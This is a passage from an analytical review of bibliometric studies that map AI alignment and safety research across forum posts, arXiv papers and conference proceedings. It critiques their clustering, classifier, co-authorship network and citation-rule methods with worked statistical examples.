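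The dataset stores authors as a list of names, without an identifier for each person, so someone who signs papers with a full name and posts under a username can appear as two authors. Kirchner and colleagues gave most forum writers an initial and a surname in their ranking of productive authors. They had apparently matched at least some accounts to people, but they do not explain how in their description of the methods. They left "Diffractor", with 44 articles in one topic group, under that pseudonym. The LessWrong crawl of 2026 kept each account's permanent identifier along with its username and display name. Such an identifier would let the dataset follow an account through a change of name, but linking the account to a paper's author would still require public evidence, such as a profile page. Analysts should not guess, since some authors use a pseudonym to avoid being identified.

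Even perfect matching would not recover every co-author. Some Alignment Forum users could not list co-authors on a post until 2019, and Kirchner and colleagues suspected that many people still did not know about the option. Part of the difference in team size between posts and papers may therefore come from the forum's software.

The 2022 team removed repeated entries from their list of papers, but the dataset has no documented field that links a post to the paper it later became. Matching titles isn't enough to find these pairs. For example, the team announced the dataset in a forum post that was a shortened version of their paper, with the same figures but a different title, so a program that compared only titles would count two works. Comparing authors and text would be more likely to catch the match.

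The 2022 version of the dataset kept the bibliographies from the LaTeX source of arXiv papers. The team also added 1,679 arXiv papers cited by the 707 papers they had selected. Forum posts have no bibliography field. Their authors usually cite by linking, so an analyst would have to extract the links from the text, or collect the posts again if the conversion had removed them, and then treat different addresses for the same document as one. For papers, the later format lists only the titles of cited works, so the analyst has to match each title to a document before counting the citation.

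## Topic clustering of forum posts and papers together

In the paper that introduced the dataset (listed on arXiv under a different title, *Researching Alignment Research*, 2022), Kirchner and colleagues also used it to map the field. They clustered Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers, grouping documents with similar embeddings without needing labels in advance. Clustering can put a post and a paper on the same subject into one group, so it can show what researchers work on regardless of where they publish. How well it does this depends on how well the method handles two very different kinds of writing.

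### From text to clusters

The team clustered arXiv papers using only each paper's title and abstract, joined into one text. Forum posts usually have no abstract, so the team used the title and first two to five paragraphs instead.

The team ran this text through SPECTER, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI that turns a paper's title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers. SPECTER's developers trained it on groups of three scientific papers: one paper, a second that it cites and a third that it does not cite. They adjusted the model until the first paper's embedding tended to lie closer to the second's than to the third's. The trained model takes only text as input, so it can process a forum post that has no recorded citations.

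To find groups among the embeddings, the team used k-means. The analyst chooses the number of groups, *k*, and the program places *k* centres among the documents. It assigns every document to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its documents, and repeats these two steps until no document changes group. The aim is to keep documents close to their centres, which means making this sum as small as possible:

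*S* = Σᵢ ‖*xᵢ* − *cᵢ*‖²

Here *xᵢ* is the embedding of document *i*, and *cᵢ* is the centre of its group.

More groups always allow a smaller *S*, which reaches zero when every document has its own group. Analysts therefore often use the elbow method, which plots *S* against the number of groups and looks for the point after which extra groups reduce *S* only slightly. Suppose four documents had embeddings of one number each: 1, 2, 9 and 10. With one group, *S* is 65. With two groups it drops to 1, and with three it is 0.5. The curve bends sharply at two, so an analyst would choose two groups. The team plotted the same kind of curve for their documents and chose five.

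To visualize the 768-dimensional data, the team drew a two-dimensional map with a method called UMAP. UMAP links each document to its nearest neighbours (250 in this case) and then arranges the documents so that linked ones stay close together. The map cannot preserve every distance, so a wide gap between two groups may mean little.

One reader thought the clusters were computed from the two-dimensional map and worried that important information had been lost. The team replied that k-means had used all 768 dimensions. The clusters overlap slightly on the map, which could not happen if k-means had used only the map's two coordinates.

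### The five clusters

The program returned five numbered groups. The team looked at which researchers had written the most articles in each group, skimmed some of the articles, and then named the groups.

| Cluster | Documents | Share | Authors with the most articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | 18% | Levine (55), Abbeel (34), Dragan (29), Russell (23), Armstrong (22) |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | 31% | Armstrong (154), Garrabrant (95), Demski (94), Wentworth (57), "Diffractor" (44) |
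| Tool alignment | 593 | 19% | Steinhardt (20), Hendrycks (17), Hubinger (14), Christiano (13), Kohli (11) |
| AI governance | 383 | 12% | Kokotajlo (21), Dafoe (19), Worley (11), Clark (10), Armstrong (9) |
| Value alignment | 670 | 21% | Armstrong (54), Byrnes (32), Christiano (29), Ngo (25), Shah (25) |

Agent alignment concerns systems that act in an environment and usually learn from rewards. Alignment foundations covers attempts to clarify the field's basic concepts. Tool alignment concerns systems that turn an input into an output, and the team's main example was large language models. AI governance covers the politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI. Value alignment is about learning what people prefer and preventing AI systems from acting against those preferences.

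The team warned that such descriptions might soon become inaccurate because the field was growing fast. The distinction between tools and agents has since become less clear, as developers now run language models as agents.

The five clusters add up to 3,201 documents, but the source table lists only 2,845 for the two sources (2,138 posts and 707 papers). Kirchner and colleagues do not explain the 356 extra documents. The table describes a later copy of the data than the one they analysed, but a later copy should contain more posts. They may have removed duplicates or damaged files in between. If all 356 extra documents were in alignment foundations, the true size of that cluster would be 632, and value alignment would be the largest. If the extra documents were spread across the clusters in proportion to size, the order would stay the same.

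Forum posts made up most of the alignment foundations, value alignment and AI governance clusters, while the agent alignment and tool alignment clusters were mainly arXiv papers. The team described the Forum research as theoretical and the arXiv research as applied, which agrees with the Forum moderator's view of which work journals accept. Counting only arXiv papers would therefore miss most of the largest cluster.

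### Concentration among authors

Most researchers in the corpus had written fewer than five articles, while six had written more than 60. To compare the clusters, Kirchner and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient for each one, a measure that economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 when every author has written the same number of articles, and it approaches 1 when one author among many has written nearly everything. For *n* authors with *x₁*, *x₂*, …, *xₙ* articles and an average of *x̄*, the formula is

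*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

The numerator adds up the differences in post counts between all pairs of authors, counting each pair twice. If three authors have 1, 1 and 10 posts, the average is 4 and the differences are 0, 9 and 9, so the numerator is 2 × 18 = 36. The denominator is 2 × 3² × 4 = 72, so *G* is 0.5. With three authors, *G* cannot exceed two-thirds.

Alignment foundations had the highest coefficient of the five clusters. This is consistent with the table of leading authors, where the top five wrote up to 45% of the articles in alignment foundations, compared with up to 13% in tool alignment. The true shares may be lower, because an article two of them co-wrote counts twice. The team concluded that research on foundations depended on comparatively few people and was poorly connected to applied work.

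Part of this inequality may come from the venues, since a post often takes less work than a paper.

Long author lists on papers also affect the coefficient. If one paper by ten new authors were added to the example above, there would be 13 authors, twelve with one article and one with ten. *G* would fall from 0.5 to 0.38, even though the prolific author had written just as much. Posts on the Forum typically have one author or a small team, while some of the arXiv papers have more than 60. This makes it hard to compare a cluster made up mostly of posts with one mostly of papers. Comparing clusters on their posts and papers separately would be fairer.

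The finding about poor connections needs other evidence too, because the team inferred it from the distance between groups on the map. Similar wording is only an indirect sign that researchers use each other's work. Citations and links would be more direct evidence.

### The false decline in arXiv papers

The number of articles per year in the corpus rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. Some of that growth reflects the opening of the Alignment Forum in 2018, which gave researchers a new place to publish. The number of Forum posts kept increasing, but the number of arXiv papers dropped steeply after 2019.

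The team suspected that their own sources caused the drop. Many of their reading lists, including Riedel and Deibel's bibliography, dated from 2020 or earlier, so recent papers were unlikely to enter the corpus. In the forum version of their paper, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, they called the decline spurious and said they had fixed the problem in the published dataset.

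To repair it, the team trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers. They used logistic regression, which multiplies each of a document's 768 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). Training adjusted the weights to give high scores to the hand-selected alignment papers and low scores to papers that these cite but that the team had not selected. The team used 80% of the papers for training and kept 20% for testing.

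The classifier reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75 on the test papers, which means that a randomly chosen alignment paper gets a higher score than a randomly chosen cited paper three times out of four. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. An AUC of 0.75 does not mean that 75% of the classifier's decisions are correct, because AUC does not involve a cutoff between acceptance and rejection.

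Kirchner and colleagues described this as good performance, but it is a moderate result on a difficult test. SPECTER is trained to give papers embeddings similar to those of the papers they cite, so the classifier had to separate two groups with similar embeddings. Some of the cited papers may also have been alignment research that the team had missed. If so, classifying them correctly was counted as an error.

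In a further test, the classifier rejected papers on quantum physics and accepted most Alignment Forum posts. Quantum physics papers are easy to reject, however, and the team needed to sort papers within arXiv's AI section. They scored every paper there and kept those above 75%, a cutoff they chose by looking at the scores of Forum posts and at individual papers. This added 4,621 papers to the 707 chosen by hand, so the classifier selected about 87% of the arXiv alignment papers in the enlarged dataset.

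### Why a low base rate matters

How many of the 4,621 papers are really about alignment depends heavily on the base rate, the share of alignment papers among all those the classifier scored. The base rate was fairly high in the test set, because the hand-selected papers made up about 30% of the two groups, but it was surely much lower in arXiv's AI section.

The figures below are invented. They are based on a hypothetical classifier that accepts half of all alignment papers and wrongly accepts 5% of other papers. These rates are compatible with an AUC of 0.75.

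| Invented collection | Alignment papers | Other papers | Rightly accepted | Wrongly accepted | Accepted papers about alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 300 | 700 | 150 | 35 | 81% |
| Whole AI section | 1,000 | 49,000 | 500 | 2,450 | 17% |

The same classifier accepts mostly relevant papers from the first collection but mostly irrelevant ones from the second, because the second contains many more irrelevant papers.

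The real results may well be better, because many papers in the AI section probably look less like alignment research than the cited papers do. The classifier may therefore have wrongly accepted fewer than 5% of them. If it wrongly accepted 1%, the second collection would yield 490 wrong papers and 500 right ones. Checking a random sample of the 4,621 papers by hand could settle the question.

False positives also affect the trend. After adding the new papers, the team found that alignment papers on arXiv had grown as fast as posts on the Forum. But arXiv's AI section was also growing quickly. Suppose it doubled from 5,000 to 10,000 papers in a year while the number of alignment papers stayed at 100. With the error rates in the table, the classifier would accept 295 papers in the first year and 545 in the second, an apparent growth of 85% that comes entirely from false positives.

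When a reader asked how the team knew the decline was spurious, the team cited the age of its reading lists and the new curve. The age of the lists is the stronger evidence because it explains the decline without relying on the classifier, but it does not show how fast the arXiv literature grew after 2019.

### Topic or writing style

SPECTER was trained on scientific papers, and forum posts are written differently. An abstract summarises a paper's problem, method and result in a few sentences. A post may open with a story, a reply to another writer or a note on how confident the author is, and state its main claim later. Posts on the same subject can therefore have quite different openings, and unrelated posts can start in the same conversational tone.

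Posts and papers tended to occupy different regions of the team's map, with a smooth transition between them. The reader who asked about the dimensions noticed that one direction seemed to run from academic to informal writing. This casts some doubt on the finding that theory appears on the Forum and applied work on arXiv. If style influences the embeddings, k-means will tend to separate posts from papers even when they discuss the same topics, so each cluster will seem to belong to one venue.

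Matt Brooks, Alejandro Botas and Rob Gordon faced the same ambiguity when they analyzed the EA Forum. Brooks used embeddings to find pairs of people with similar comments, and noted that each pair might write in similar ways, about similar topics, or both.

Kirchner and colleagues offered some evidence that their clusters reflect topics. Different researchers dominated different clusters, even though SPECTER's input did not include authors' names, and the most frequent words in each cluster fitted its label. Both observations are weaker evidence for comparing a cluster of posts with a cluster of papers. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, the leading researchers in the alignment foundations cluster, are known for work published on the Forum, while Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, the leading researchers in the agent alignment cluster, publish machine-learning papers. A split based purely on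 style would also have put these two pairs in different clusters.

The evidence is better for divisions within one venue. Alignment foundations, value alignment and AI governance all consist mostly of posts, but only Stuart Armstrong, who wrote prolifically across topics, is among the five leading authors in more than one of them. Agent alignment and tool alignment both consist mostly of papers and share no leading authors. The difference between posts and papers cannot explain either separation in authorship.

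Works that exist as both a post and a paper would allow a direct test. If the two versions usually fall into the same cluster, topic affects the clustering more than style does. An analyst could also subtract the average post embedding from each post's embedding, and the average paper embedding from each paper's, before running k-means. This would remove the average difference in style between posts and papers, but also any average difference in topic.

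### How stable the clusters are

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged that their choice of the number of clusters was partly subjective, and cautioned that articles in the same cluster may not share a method or research agenda. They presented the clusters as a comparatively unbiased baseline for judging the maps that alignment researchers had drawn by hand. The clustering did not use those maps as input, but the team's choices of sources, text, model and *k* still shaped the result.

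One of those choices was to cluster the documents before adding the classifier's papers. A reader asked whether including these papers would change the clusters. The team replied that they had redrawn the UMAP plot with the extra papers, and the original clusters still occupied distinct regions. The new papers also filled some of the gap between alignment foundations and agent alignment. The team conceded that the clusters might look slightly different if they ran k-means again.

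The redrawn map is limited evidence that the clusters are stable. SPECTER embeds each document separately, so adding papers does not change the existing embeddings. Documents that were close together stay close, and a map based on closeness will usually keep them in the same area. But new documents can move the cluster centres in k-means. The 4,621 added papers outnumber the 3,201 documents in the original analysis, so rerunning k-means might well divide the applied research into more clusters and merge some of the theoretical ones.

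A study of a neighbouring field used more thorough checks. *Whose fairness?* (2026) clustered the abstracts of 692 papers on bias in AI and compared three embedding models. Its authors also reported two standard measures of quality:

- The silhouette score shows how well separated the clusters are. For each document, *a* is the average distance to the other documents in its cluster and *b* is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The document's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two, which gives a value between −1 and 1. The average over all documents was 0.69.
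- The adjusted Rand index shows how far two ways of grouping the same documents agree. It is 1 if they match perfectly and about 0 if they agree no more than chance would produce. The computed clusters and the authors' own subject categories scored 0.53.

Even there, the number of clusters fell from four to three when the authors checked whether their result depended on having tuned the UMAP projection, and the agreement with their categories fell to 0.36.

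An analyst could repeat the 2022 clustering with another embedding model or with the added papers, then use the adjusted Rand index to measure how closely the new clusters match the original ones. Repeating it with four or six clusters instead of five would show which of the original clusters depend on the choice of *k*.

### Later clusterings

Most later studies have clustered either forum posts or papers, but not the two together. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, published on LessWrong, examined posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The dataset contained 901 posts and 12,768 comments. The study used BERTopic, which clusters embeddings and lists the characteristic words of each cluster. The clustering algorithm was HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions of documents and does not need the number of clusters in advance.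 This produced 108 topics.

The authors used these topics to choose posts for close reading. They had expected a topic with the words "language, llm, llms, actor" to be about language models that act as agents, but in the posts "actor" usually meant a person, as in "bad actor". Kirchner and colleagues based their labels on frequent words and a quick look at the articles, so some could be wrong in a similar way.

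From their reading, the authors distinguished two ways of discussing risk. Abstract discussions were about future threats, such as a superintelligence with the wrong goals, and tangible ones about the misuse of existing systems. They wrote 32 example sentences for each kind, embedded them along with 884 posts, and assigned each post to the kind whose sentences it resembled more.

On a sample of 40 posts, this method agreed with the consensus of three human coders 85% of the time, slightly above the 80% agreement between pairs of coders. Because the sample was small, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT to 39.5% after it. The authors thought this probably overstated the change because many posts mix both kinds, but their more cautious measures showed a shift in the same direction.

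The study also shows how the method can change an analyst's conclusions about a community. The two topics chosen for close reading shared only 3.8% of their writers, which first suggested two separate groups. After classifying all the posts, the researchers reported that up to 94% of writers had contributed to both kinds of discussion, and they concluded that the forum had one shared debate. The overlap fell to 2.3% when they counted only the clearest posts.

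The 94% figure is hard to accept as stated, because the corpus had an average of only about two posts for each of its 454 authors. If each post had only one label, almost every author would have needed to write one post of each kind, and hardly anyone could have written more than two. Either the calculation left out many authors or it counted some posts as both kinds.

Brooks divided the EA Forum's posts from 2024 and 2025 into 2, 5, 12, 30 and 60 clusters. He found the clusters of little interest by themselves, but the team used them to compare effective altruism's cause areas. These include global health and animal welfare, so the clusters cover more than alignment research. Using several numbers of clusters avoids presenting any one of them as correct.

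Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics. They cited the 2022 analysis to support the point that new safety research often appears as preprints and blog posts, but added only preprints to their corpus. They first explored the papers with BERTopic, then developed their categories by hand over three rounds. One author assigned each paper to up to three categories. This scheme could list a paper on governing language models under both governance and tool alignment, whereas k-means would have to place it in only one.

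Studies that exclude forum posts give a different picture of the field. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) mapped terms that occur together in peer-reviewed papers, found four clusters, and interpreted AI safety as an extension of traditional safety engineering. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. These studies cannot show whether theoretical research shrank or continued on the forums.

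*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* may lead to a new joint map of forum posts and papers. Its author started with about 350 papers and collected about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude then read the roughly 3,000 that it was confident were about AI safety. A reader of the project's LessWrong post suggested clustering the embeddings and having a language model summarise each cluster. The author plans to add forum posts, but these mostly cite by linking, so the three-citation requirement would be hard to apply and they would probably need a different rule.

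## Counts based on conferences, databases and citation links

Because compiling thousands of documents by hand is slow, several recent counts start from an existing list: the accepted papers of a conference, the records of a large database, or the papers that cite a known set of works. These lists are long and the rules for using them are easy to state, but they contain few or no forum posts.

### Safety papers at three conferences

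In 2026, a team counted the AI safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. The count covers all 55,794 papers accepted to the main conferences since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety (work on frontier systems and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

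| Year | On AI safety | All accepted | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The share rose about 25-fold, but the 2019 share is based on only nine papers. Three more papers that year would make the rise 19-fold, and three fewer would make it 38-fold. The jump between 2023 and 2024 is based on larger counts. The missing NeurIPS papers will probably not change the 2026 share much, because the three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers.

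Any count that picks a small class out of a large collection can be inflated by wrongly accepted papers, but the low figures for the early years suggest that there are few here. In 2019 the model accepted 9 of 2,701 papers, so it was probably accepting no more than about 0.3% of the papers on other subjects. At that rate, about 37 of the 999 papers it accepted in 2026 would be errors. The error rate may have risen since 2019, because many more papers now concern language models and share a vocabulary with safety research. The team calls the boundaries with the neighbouring classes "inherently fuzzy" and has published the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so others can check a sample.

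The model also gave each safety paper one of 17 topics. These are the four largest, the five smallest, and agent foundations:

| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% |
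| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biorisk | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | 2 | 0.1% |

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures. Control research is the search for safeguards that work even if a model tries to get around them. Model organisms are models that researchers train to have a flaw so they can study it. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

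Some of the smallest counts may be small because each paper gets only one topic. A paper that trains a deceptive model and then tries to detect the deception, for example, could count under model organisms, scheming or monitoring. Interpretability, the largest topic, counts as safety, while explainable AI, which also tries to make models understandable, belongs to another class. A slightly different labelling prompt could move many papers between the two.

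### The shrinking share of safety organisations

The team then searched the full texts for names from a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. A language model checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a mention. About 600 papers had a confirmed link to at least one name on the list.

In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a listed safety organisation. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve had one, or 16%. Nine papers are too few for a good baseline, but the share also fell relative to all earlier years combined. Subtracting 2026 from the totals leaves about 450 linked papers among roughly 1,330, or 34%. Safety organisations are publishing more each year, but researchers outside them account for most of the growth. The team describes its figures as a lower bound because it searched only the first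 page and the start of the acknowledgements. The figures may also exaggerate the decline if the list lacks newer organisations.

The ranking of organisations depends on how papers are credited. When the team assigned each paper to one lead organisation, MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, came first with 48 papers. The Montreal institute Mila had 46 and Google DeepMind had 42. When the team counted every affiliation, Google DeepMind appeared on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. The first ranking favours Mila because the model could name it as the lead organisation on papers its members had only co-written or mentored, while a company received credit only if its authors led the work. Riedel and Deibel's fractional credit would have treated Mila and the companies alike.

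Funding is far more concentrated than authorship. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, while the next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10.

The team says that counting accepted conference papers misses rejected and unsubmitted work, including workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, and that this is a large part of safety research. It may extend the count to arXiv and possibly to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. For now, researchers who publish only on the forums are not counted, and the finding that safety organisations' share is shrinking applies only to conference papers. An organisation that moved its work from conferences to posts would seem to have left the field.

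### Collaboration between safety and ethics researchers

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used conference papers to study whether AI safety researchers collaborate with AI ethics researchers, who work on present harms such as bias and discrimination.

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in AI ethics, fairness or secure machine learning. They kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then removed papers whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442. In a check of 120 decisions, the two annotators agreed with the model on 91% and 94% of them.

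A paper's score is the share of its keyword matches that come from the safety list, so a "pure" safety paper scores 1 and a pure ethics paper scores 0. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. Some keywords are very general. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "copyright" and "hate speech". A paper on tricking a model into producing hate speech could count as mixed just because of its vocabulary.

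Roytburg and Miller scored authors in the same way from all their papers. Their main network is a co-authorship network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

**Homophily** is the share of links that join two authors from the same group. If *S* is the number of links between two safety authors, *E* the number between two ethics authors and *C* the number of links across the groups, then

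*H* = (*S* + *E*) / (*S* + *E* + *C*)

Roytburg and Miller found an *H* of 83.1%, the source of their claim that over 80% of collaborations fall within either safety or ethics. For safety authors alone, *S*/(*S* + *C*) was 73.5%, and the equivalent measure for ethics authors was 68.2%, so there were about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the groups. If authors in groups of these sizes chose partners without regard to field, *H* would be about 51%, so the result is well above chance.

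Part of that excess follows from the definitions. An author counts as pure safety or pure ethics only if none of their papers matches a keyword from the other list. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot share a paper in the corpus, because every paper there matches at least one keyword, which would be from the wrong list for one of them. Any link between the groups must therefore involve a mixed author. Mixed authors make up 51% of the network, and the three percentages fit the formula only if Roytburg and Miller assigned each of them to one side or the other. They do not explain how they did this.

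Co-authors get their labels partly from the papers they share, which makes them look alike. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, which removes both this similarity and any real preference for one's own field. A stricter test would label each pair of authors using only the papers they did not write together.

Their second network mostly avoids the problem. It links papers that share an author, and each paper's label comes from its own text. In this network *H* was 71.2%, but only 46.5% for safety papers. More than half of the links from safety papers in this calculation therefore led to ethics papers, which is hard to reconcile with a "deeply insular" structure.

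**Bridge concentration** measures how much the connections between safety and ethics researchers depend on a few people. A shortest path is the chain with the fewest co-authors that connects two researchers. Roytburg and Miller found that 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers ran through the 5% of authors with the most co-authors, about 230 people.

The abstract attributes over 85% of the bridges to 5% of *papers*, but the results table counts authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the top 5% of authors still lay on 86.4% of the paths. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the co-authorship network as a whole, where a few prolific people connect everyone, and has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics. The network also became no more fragile than chance would predict. After they removed the 200 best-connected authors,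 the figure fell to 50.8% in the real network and 47.5% in the shuffled one.

**Reachability** is the share of author pairs connected by a chain of a given length. At five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled network. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics were connected at that length, so ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. At seven steps, the difference between cross-group and within-group pairs was no longer statistically significant.

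The evidence therefore supports a weaker tendency to work within one's own field than the headline suggests, and it covers only part of the alignment community. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they lack peer review and may duplicate conference papers. They also argued that they could find relevant preprints only by following links between works, which would distort a study of those links. They did not discuss forum posts as a possible source, although they cited an Alignment Forum post on outer and inner misalignment when explaining what alignment means.

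### A much larger count

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) is a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its latest figures, for 2019 to 2024, include 11,829 safety articles with an author at a US organisation, or 21% of the total. China follows with 6,772, or 12%. These figures imply a total of roughly 56,000 articles, about 24 times the number of safety papers in the conference count.

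Much of the difference comes from the definition. ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This covers alignment, but also explainability, bias, the testing of deployed systems and robustness to noisy data. The conference count put explainability and fairness in separate classes. The organisations at the top of ETO's list reflect its broad definition. Carnegie Mellon University leads with 646 articles, and Tsinghua University has 588. The car-parts maker Robert Bosch is among the top ten companies, with 93 articles, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not.

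ETO's definition is narrow in that it normally excludes research agendas, normative arguments about ethics and studies of safety research itself. Under its guidance to annotators, an article was also less likely to qualify if its main contribution was to reframe a problem or define questions for later work. Much of the theoretical writing on the Alignment Forum does this, so a good part of it might not qualify even if ETO collected forum posts.

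The total is also large because the sources are broad. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the underlying collection holds more than 280 million articles from journals, preprint servers and similar venues. The safety count can therefore include a paper in a medical journal or an arXiv preprint that no conference accepted.

To select articles, ETO first had staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and mark each as relevant to safety or not. Other researchers repeated the task for 256 of these and agreed 75% of the time, which suggests that the definition is hard to apply. ETO then trained a classifier, partly from keyword rules. On articles that staff had labelled, its precision was 73.1%, so about 27 of every 100 articles it accepted were not about safety. Its recall was 79.8%, so it missed about one in five safety articles.

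These two errors partly cancel. If the same rates held for all 56,000 articles, the true number would be 56,000 × 0.731 / 0.798, or about 51,000. But staff picked some of the labelled articles because they came from conferences and workshops related to safety. In AI research as a whole, where safety work is rare, precision may well be lower.

ETO's count of safety papers is larger than the conference count, but its share is smaller. In April 2025, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put safety at about 2% of all AI research, whereas the conference count found 6.1% for 2025 with a much stricter definition. ETO's denominator includes AI applications in every discipline, and applied papers in fields such as medicine far outnumber those on safety. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine for 2019 to 2024, or about a tenth of AI research.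 That implies about 2 million AI articles in total, so the 56,000 on safety would be just under 3%.

### Why the US share seems to fall

ETO has published three sets of figures, and the US share drops sharply from each set to the next. The first set is from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (April 2024). The table's first two US counts and its last total are calculated from the published shares.

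| Published | Years covered | Articles | US share | US articles | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 40% | 12,000 | 12% |
| April 2025 | 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 30% | 13,500 | 12% |
| 2026 | 2019–2024 | 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% |

The US count fell by about 1,700 articles between ETO's last two editions, but this doesn't show that American researchers are losing ground. The periods covered differ by only one year, with 2024 replacing 2018. By ETO's own figures, annual US output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so this replacement should have raised the US count. At least some of the articles in the earlier edition must have lost their US label or left the data altogether.

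ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* (October 2025) describes two changes that could have had this effect. ETO introduced a new method for matching authors to organisations, and warned that it had lowered some publication counts. ETO also dropped the commercial database Web of Science, which removed about 7% of the articles. ETO found this loss fairly even across regions and fields, so the new matching method is the likelier cause of a change in one country's share.

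Neither change can explain the drop from 40% to 30%, which came before both. Missing data may have caused it. ETO counts an article without affiliation data in the total for its field but may not count it for any country. If the newest articles lacked this information more often, this would push down every country's measured share, and only a country whose output was growing quickly, as China's was, would hold steady. The April 2024 and April 2025 figures are not enough to show whether this happened.

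The latest shares are the best of the three for comparing countries at one point in time. The 40%, 30% and 21% figures should not be read as a trend.

### Following citation links

A different way to build a corpus is to start with a few known papers and follow the citations. The database of safety papers that Claude read works this way. Its author asked Claude to find as many AI safety papers and existing lists as it could, which produced the roughly 350 seed papers. To qualify, any other paper had to cite at least three of them. In symbols, if *R* is the set of works in a paper's references and *S* is the seed list, this means

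|*R* ∩ *S*| ≥ 3

About 8,000 papers qualified, and Claude read, summarised and tagged the roughly 3,000 that it confidently judged to be about AI safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers. The extra papers may be later additions, since readers can submit missing papers.

The rule is good at finding papers whose titles would never match a keyword, and it needs no list of organisations. But citing three safety papers is only weak evidence that a paper is itself about safety, since Claude left out more than half of the papers that did. The author thought most of the papers in the database were not substantive and mainly served academic careers.

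The threshold of three can exclude forum posts and some of the papers that depend on them most. Suppose a post discusses and links to five of the seed papers. It scores 0 because no citation database has recorded a reference list for it. Now suppose an arXiv paper builds on forum research and cites two seed papers and six posts. It scores 2 and is also excluded, even though it is plainly about alignment.

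It also favours recent work, because a paper can cite only what already exists. If the 350 seeds had been published at an even rate from 2020 to 2025, a paper from the start of 2021 could cite about 58 of them, while one from 2026 could cite all 350. The author therefore expects the worst gaps in 2020 and 2021. A chart of the database by year would exaggerate the field's growth.

Research that appears on the web first is a borderline case. A reader pointed to two sources of such work, the Transformer Circuits Thread and *Distill*. The author found that most of the Transformer Circuits articles had arXiv copies and were already in the database, but two were missing, along with everything from *Distill*. The reader, a former member of the Transformer Circuits team, replied that the arXiv copies had almost no citations.

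A low citation count would not by itself exclude an article, because the rule depends on which works a paper cites, not on how often it is cited. But researchers who use these articles presumably cite the web version. If one of the articles is a seed and the database records only its arXiv copy, those citations will not be counted, and some of the researchers' papers will fall short of the three seed citations they need. Treating both versions as one work would fix this.

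The author's first search, before the citation rule, found a couple of forum posts, but the author could not find a systematic way to collect more. One reader replied with a list of forum writers whose work should be included, and added that many other good posts came from people who had written very few. A list of authors would miss those posts, just as a list of organisations misses independent researchers.

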